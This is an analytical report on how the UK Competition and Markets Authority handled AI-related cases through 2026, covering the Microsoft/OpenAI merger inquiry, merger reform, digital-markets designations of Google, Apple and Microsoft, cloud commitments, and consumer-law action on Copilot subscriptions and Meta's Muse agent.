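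The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 changed the CMA's mind about investigating the company's partnership with Microsoft. The board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Two days later Microsoft said it had hired Altman to lead a new research laboratory. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft offered all of them jobs. By the end of 21 November OpenAI had announced Altman's return and a largely new board. On 8 December the CMA asked for comments on the partnership.

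After reviewing internal documents, CMA officials decided that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, which had nothing to do with the partnership, and it hardly dealt with the board directly. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. But OpenAI's executives and staff had organised the petition, and Microsoft was consulted on the new board only through Altman and did not have the decisive say.

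The rest of the evidence concerned three sources of power:

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had few formal rights. It had never used an earlier right to appoint a director, and it held a non-voting observer's seat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit only from December 2023 to July 2024. Its funding still gave it "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged $4.4 billion of bank credit.

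The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computing power. Then, on 21 January 2025, Microsoft announced looser terms. It would have a right of first refusal on new capacity, and OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training, which made possible the $100 billion Stargate project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to the service through which other businesses connect their software to OpenAI's models.

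**Intellectual property.** Some of OpenAI's commercial plans needed Microsoft's consent. In 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the plan did not go ahead. But OpenAI also made a deal with Apple, developed its models independently and launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said directly targeted its own business customers.

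Officials concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI, which it used to align OpenAI's plans with its own, but that it could not set OpenAI's policy. They relied "particularly" on the recent changes to the computing terms. Since there was no new change of control, there was no merger to review.

The CMA therefore never ruled on whether the partnership harmed competition, including whether Microsoft might restrict competitors' access to OpenAI's models in cloud computing and office software, as it had been concerned. It wrote that its decision on the partnership "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise from its operation", so headlines about the CMA "clearing" the partnership are wrong on this point. The CMA could still examine the same products under other powers, as it later did with Microsoft's business software.

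### Politics and delay

Critics suspected that pressure for growth had decided the case, which the CMA dropped six weeks after the change of chair. The CMA's executive director for mergers signed the decision, so the independence of its panel does not answer that suspicion. The law also left some room for judgement. At phase 1 it is enough that a merger "may be the case", and the CMA admitted that there was no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, so an authority that wanted to continue the case could probably have found an argument for doing so.

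There is better evidence for the CMA's explanation. Before its chair changed, the CMA had already found that three other AI partnerships fell outside its powers. Fortune reported in May 2024 that European regulators also saw no need for a formal investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI, because the deal fell short of a takeover. The timing of the CMA's decision fits both accounts, since Microsoft announced the new computing terms six weeks earlier, on the day Bokkerink left the CMA. The CMA also cites details of those terms that the companies gave it in October 2024, two months before ministers wrote to it about growth.

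The contract changes are enough to explain the result. But at the companies' request, the CMA removed much of its evidence about Microsoft's influence from the published text, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

The complaint about delay is harder to answer. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* puts the length of the process at 15 months from start to finish. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry lasted from 4 to 5 March 2025. The limit of 40 working days for a phase 1 inquiry runs only from the formal launch, so it did not apply to the preceding 15 months. The CMA defended the delay by saying that the case was complex and the partnership kept changing.

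The delay affected the CMA's answer, because the CMA was judging Microsoft's control at the time of the decision. In early 2024 Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive computing supplier and had an observer on the board. The CMA might have found no de facto control then either, but its case for that finding would have been weaker. The CMA does not say whether its inquiry encouraged the companies to loosen their ties. If it did, the delay may have helped competition without any ruling.

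### Later changes and the reform of merger control

The decision covered the partnership only "in its current form". At the time, OpenAI was planning to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, and the CMA did not know how large Microsoft's stake would be. When the companies announced the new structure in October 2025, Microsoft had about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Losing that right would make it harder to argue that Microsoft had de facto control than it was in March. A later increase in Microsoft's control could still open a new four-month period for review.

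Meanwhile, the CMA and the government were narrowing the merger tests. The CMA revised its guidance in October 2025, which Linklaters thought made the tests somewhat clearer. In January 2026 the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* proposed going further by changing the law. The CMA would have to assess share of supply using a closed list of measures (value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and number of workers) and, as Weil explains, could no longer use any other criterion. Material influence and de facto control would also get closed lists. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* gives a shareholding of at least 15% as one possible threshold.

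These changes could matter a lot for AI, though Linklaters called them modest. In the Inflection case, the CMA measured share by website visits to mostly free chatbots. Visits are not a value, cost or price, so the CMA would have to argue that they were a quantity. The effect on partnerships will depend largely on how the final list treats supply contracts, since being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing was one of Microsoft's main sources of influence over it.

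Ministers also want to abolish the panel's role in in-depth cases. Committees of the CMA's board would decide them instead, with executives, non-executive directors and outside experts as members, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The change would not have affected the five AI cases, none of which reached an in-depth investigation, but in future cases it would bring decisions closer to a board whose chair ministers appoint. Freshfields, another law firm, objected that merging companies would lose a protection designed to ensure fairness and get nothing in return. McDonald's response for the consumer group Which?, *DBT's consultation on Refining our Competition Regime*, found a lack of evidence for several of the proposals. In its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* response, the CMA supported "the vast majority" of them.

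The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026. Menon (2026), in *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*, reported that the bill would give the board a role in merger decisions. Norton Rose Fulbright noted that ministers had not yet formally responded to their own consultation. They still had not responded on 30 October, when the government was "analysing your feedback" on proposals it now labelled as the previous administration's. The panel and the older, more flexible tests were therefore almost certainly still in force in December 2026.

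## AI under the digital markets and consumer powers, 2025 to 2026

In the merger inquiry, the CMA could examine Microsoft's influence over OpenAI only if Microsoft had reached a new level of control. Under the digital markets rules, in force since January 2025, the CMA assesses how much power a firm has in a particular activity. It can therefore examine Copilot in Microsoft's office software, whatever Microsoft's legal relationship with the developer of the model Copilot uses.

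### How a firm comes under the rules

The CMA designates a firm for a specific digital activity, such as general search, and not for everything it does. The activity must have a link to the UK, and the firm's turnover must exceed £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. The firm must also have "substantial and entrenched market power" in the activity, which the CMA has to assess by looking at least five years ahead. Finally, it must hold a position of strategic significance. According to the CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), any one of four conditions is enough for that:

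- the firm has reached significant size or scale in the activity
- a significant number of other businesses use the firm's service in their own work
- the firm could extend its market power into a range of other activities
- the firm can determine or substantially influence how other businesses behave

The CMA has nine months to decide whether to designate a firm, with extensions in special situations, and must first consult on a proposed decision. Designation does not imply wrongdoing. A designated firm must report certain mergers to the CMA before completing them. The CMA can set rules for how the firm runs the activity only by imposing conduct requirements, each of which must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. Before imposing one, the CMA must consult on it and show that it is proportionate, but need not prove that the firm has already done harm. The CMA can also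 make a "pro-competition intervention" if a further investigation finds an adverse effect on competition.

The power to act before harm occurs suits AI, where the CMA fears acting too late, as it did with the large platforms. The five-year forecast is harder to make, because a new kind of AI product might weaken an established firm's power or make that power harder to challenge. The CMA has to judge which is more likely while the products are still changing.

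### Google search

The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews (AI-written summaries above ordinary results) and AI Mode (a conversational form of search). The CMA left out Google's separate Gemini assistant but said it would review that decision as people's use of the assistant developed.

In January 2026 the CMA proposed four conduct requirements, on publishers, fair ranking, data portability and user choice. The publisher requirement dealt most directly with AI. Google draws on the pages it crawls for search to produce its AI summaries, so a news site that blocks the crawler loses its place in the search results, while one that allows it may find that readers get their answers from the summary instead. Under the proposal, publishers could keep their content out of AI features such as AI Overviews, and out of the training of Google's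 other AI models, while remaining in ordinary search. Google would also have to credit publishers properly in AI results.

The CMA imposed three requirements on Google in June and consulted in September on a revised version of the user-choice requirement, according to its *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*. An opt-out gives publishers control but not payment. A single newspaper that withdraws its articles has little bargaining power if Google can summarise the same story from another publisher, so the value of the opt-out depends on how many publishers use it.

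The September plan concerns choice screens, where people pick their default search service. Google would have to show one when a UK customer first uses an Android phone or opens Chrome, and again every year. The CMA now wants AI assistants to be able to appear there. Koopman (2026), in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans*, reported that ChatGPT and its competitors have no guaranteed place because the CMA must first define an eligible AI provider. It is considering criteria that include technical and security conditions, which each assistant would then have to meet.

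Some conditions are reasonable, since a default search service has to work reliably for millions of people. But the plan seems inconsistent with the treatment of Gemini. Cardell justified the change by saying that people are increasingly using AI assistants "as their search service". If that is true of ChatGPT, it is presumably true of Gemini too, so the case for leaving Google's own assistant outside the designation is weaker than it was in 2025.

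### Commitments in place of rules

Also in October 2025, the CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. An AI assistant on a phone needs a place in the app store and access to functions that Apple or Google controls, so these cases could matter as much to AI developers as the one on search. So far the CMA has relied partly on voluntary commitments. Both companies promised developers more certainty about app distribution, and Apple promised a way to request access to functions on its devices.

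The CMA is considering binding rules on other subjects. In June 2026 it began consulting on how app developers direct customers to offers outside the app stores, known as "steering", and in October it began consulting on access to the iPhone's contactless chip. It says it is closely monitoring the adoption of AI on phones, but none of the mobile measures it lists is specifically about AI.

The CMA took a similar approach to cloud computing, which AI developers need to train and run their models. A market investigation that ended in July 2025 found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud services, and that both had significant market power. Customers faced "egress fees" for moving their data out of a cloud, and technical obstacles to using two providers together. Microsoft also charged Amazon and Google much more to license some of its key software than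 it charged customers of its own cloud, Azure, which made that software more expensive to run on a competitor's cloud.

The investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider prioritising strategic market status cases against both companies. On 25 March 2026 the board, without Gurr, decided against opening them for the time being. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the two companies had done or promised by then:

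- Customers who switch provider can move their data out free for at least 180 days. Microsoft had previously allowed 60 days and Amazon 90.
- Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than cost for moving data between them.
- Amazon and Microsoft will connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.
- Both are adopting common standards through which AI agents can connect to their cloud services.

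Critics thought this was too little. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise and expected it to raise questions about whether the CMA was under-using its powers. Ian Hastings of the law firm Pinsent Masons described the approach as "notably more restrained" than that of the European Commission, which had opened cases on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025.

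Gurr had already defended the Apple and Google commitments before MPs as a faster approach, and argued that people should judge the regime by its outcomes. The CMA adds that it can always return to formal action if a company fails to deliver. Judging the regime by its outcomes is fair, and cloud is a good test because the CMA had already set out the problems there.

On that standard the record is mixed. Switching became cheaper and easier for customers within months, but some of the improvement came from European law. Microsoft had capped data charges at cost in September 2025 to comply with the EU's Data Act, and extended the cap to the UK. The CMA found no material progress on licensing, the problem most valuable to Microsoft. *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records the CMA's view in October that the two companies could do more to improve choice. In November the CMA was still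 gathering evidence on technical barriers.

The informal route was not obviously quicker, either. If the CMA had opened cloud cases when the market investigation ended, the nine-month limit would have run out in spring 2026, about when it announced the voluntary package. It may not have had the staff to do so, because its digital markets team was shrinking and it had three other designation cases to finish at the time. Even so, the first binding rules on any firm came 17 months after the regime began.

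### Microsoft's business software

The two reasons for the next case were AI and the lack of progress on licensing. In its March paper, the CMA described the arrival of AI assistants and agents in familiar office tools as a "pivotal moment", and argued that customers should be able to combine AI software from different suppliers. It also linked the case to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which accepts that the UK cannot own every layer of the AI industry and relies instead on applications and rapid adoption. Most of the offices to which a British start-up might sell an AI tool already use Microsoft's software.

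The CMA opened the investigation, its fourth under the regime, on 14 May 2026 and said that Microsoft had more than 15 million commercial users in the UK. It estimated more than 20 million in the invitation to comment it published the same day. Either figure shows scale, which helps to establish strategic significance, but user numbers alone do not prove market power. Some of the CMA's other early figures are less striking. For example, Windows Server accounted for only 30–40% of operating system use on Microsoft's own cloud in 2024.

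The case covers office software, Windows for personal computers, Windows Server, database software and security software. The CMA suggested treating them as one activity, "Microsoft's Business Software Ecosystem", because organisations use them together to build a working environment. Its description of the office software included the Copilot features in Word, Excel and Outlook, and assistant features in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The CMA said it would investigate how far Microsoft's AI products belonged in the case.

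AI comes into all four of the problems the CMA set out to explore.

**Licensing.** The cloud findings could lead to remedies such as making Microsoft price its software on fair and non-discriminatory terms, whichever cloud a customer chooses. This would affect AI developers indirectly, by strengthening competition among the companies that rent them computing power.

**Technical access.** An assistant is much more useful if it can read a company's email, documents and calendar. If Microsoft gives Copilot deeper access to these than it gives other assistants, a rival may be a worse product even if its model is better. Access matters even more for agents, which need permission to act inside the software as well as read from it. The CMA accepts that tight integration can improve security and performance, which makes this the hardest of the four to regulate.

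**Bundling.** An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) complained that many Microsoft licences include Copilot Chat at no extra charge. A competitor then has to persuade customers to pay for something when they already have a free version.

The CMA is interested in whether prominent placement and pre-enabled settings steer people to Microsoft's tools. It noted that AI features that learn from use become more valuable the longer someone uses them, so an early default could have lasting effects.

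These are more precise versions of the fears about inputs, distribution and partnerships that Cardell described in April 2024. Unlike in 2024, the CMA may soon be able to impose rules about them.

On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft and published a roadmap of possible next steps. By then it was saying that more than a million UK businesses and public bodies used the products, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026). Cardell said that if the CMA went ahead, it would focus on giving businesses "greater freedom to choose and combine products". The CMA wants more evidence before it acts on AI. It plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms, according to *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets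 regulator* (Woollacott, 2026).

Microsoft opposed the proposal in the responses that the CMA published on 2 December. According to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), the company argued that customers choose its products for their value and can use alternatives alongside them, that the proposed scope was too broad, and that the CMA should not treat commercial success as evidence of entrenched power. In June, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, had argued more narrowly in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that Microsoft has no substantial market power with Copilot.

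That may well be right. ChatGPT and Claude both have business versions, and the CMA counts them among the AI products becoming commonplace at work. But the CMA does not have to show that Copilot dominates AI assistants. If Copilot is a feature of the office software, Microsoft's power over that software is enough, and the question is whether Microsoft can use it to help Copilot. The think tank's argument matters more if the CMA treats Copilot as a separate product, so Microsoft's complaint about scope is more important than it first appears.

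Most other respondents wanted designation. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, counted 25 organisations in favour in the June round. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing asked the CMA to include Microsoft 365 Copilot and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and argued that Microsoft's conduct ruled out another set of voluntary commitments. Google and the Open Cloud Coalition supported the proposal in the later round. The Open Cloud Coalition cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's licensing costs the UK public sector about £60 million a year.

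The number of supporters is poor evidence, since many respondents to such consultations compete with the firm in question. Google competes with Microsoft in both office software and cloud services, and is a member of the Open Cloud Coalition. The supporters' case on licensing is strong because the cloud investigation had already reached the same conclusion independently. Their case on Copilot still rests largely on what Microsoft could do, and data on which assistants customers actually choose would be better evidence.

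The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the statutory deadline for the final decision. If the CMA designated Microsoft on that date, it would be acting more than 18 months after it found that Microsoft's licensing harmed competition, and it would still have to consult on any conduct requirement. Microsoft could offer commitments in the meantime, and the CMA's May document left open accepting them instead of imposing rules, as the CMA did with Apple and Google.

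### Copilot and consumer law

The case on business software excludes people who buy Microsoft's products for themselves. The CMA is looking at their position in a separate consumer law case, which does concern Copilot.

According to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, Microsoft added new features, including Copilot, to existing subscribers' Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans from January 2025. Their subscriptions would then renew automatically at a higher price unless they chose another plan or cancelled. For a limited time, they could keep the old features on a "Classic" plan, which BTW Media reported was £25 a year cheaper.

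The CMA opened the investigation on 27 July (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). It suspects that Microsoft did not make customers' options and the difference in cost clear enough before renewal. It has made no finding and plans to give an update by the end of 2026. The case is about how Microsoft sold Copilot, so the CMA will not have to decide how well the assistant works or whether Microsoft should have bundled it. That makes the case much simpler than the one on business software, and possibly quicker.

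It is also the only investigation that the CMA's head of consumer protection, Emma Cochrane, linked to AI in her October review of the direct enforcement powers, *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). She counted 20 investigations since the powers began in April 2025. In the six months before her review, the CMA had settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines.

### AI agents and Meta's Muse

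The CMA has so far used guidance and persuasion to deal with AI agents. Earlier in 2026 it published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which mainly tells businesses that existing law applies to agents as it does to any other product or service. Businesses must treat customers fairly, give them the important information and use fair contract terms, and they remain accountable when they hand a task to AI. The guidance creates no new duties, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it thought agents were a special case.

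Consumers who let a personal agent book or buy things for them have to decide how much access and freedom to give it, usually knowing far less about its faults than the supplier does. The risks also concern more than one regulator, because an agent may handle private data and make payments. On 16 November 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the CMA works with the data protection, financial and communications regulators, published a joint letter to ministers about the responsible development of personal agents in the UK.

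Eight days later Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. The CMA (2026) published a statement the same day that applied the general law to such products in some detail. A supplier must

- explain an agent's risks and limits when people sign up, and give them the right information as they use it
- make the effects of different levels of access and autonomy clear
- let users control the agent easily
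- keep its contract terms consistent with its marketing, with no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong

Meta had told the CMA about the launch several weeks earlier. The CMA pressed it to reflect consumers' statutory rights in its terms and conditions, and Meta changed the terms. The CMA said they were now "fairer for consumers" but did not say what Meta had changed. Its emphasis on statutory rights and responsibility suggests that the changes concerned Meta's liability, though that is a guess. Without the details, neither users nor other companies planning a similar launch can tell which terms the CMA objected to or what users gained.

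Unlike in the cloud case, early contact let the CMA get the terms changed before anyone in the UK had signed up to them. An investigation would have begun after the launch. The CMA also has a credible threat, because it can fine a company directly for breaking consumer law without first designating it. It has not approved Muse and is still in discussions with Meta. It is reviewing how the agent works in practice and has asked users to report problems through an online form.

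The CMA also advised people to check an agent's settings regularly and to consider starting with the most limited mode. That is sensible advice for a new product, but it shouldn't become the main protection, because people tend to keep the default settings, and Meta chooses those defaults.
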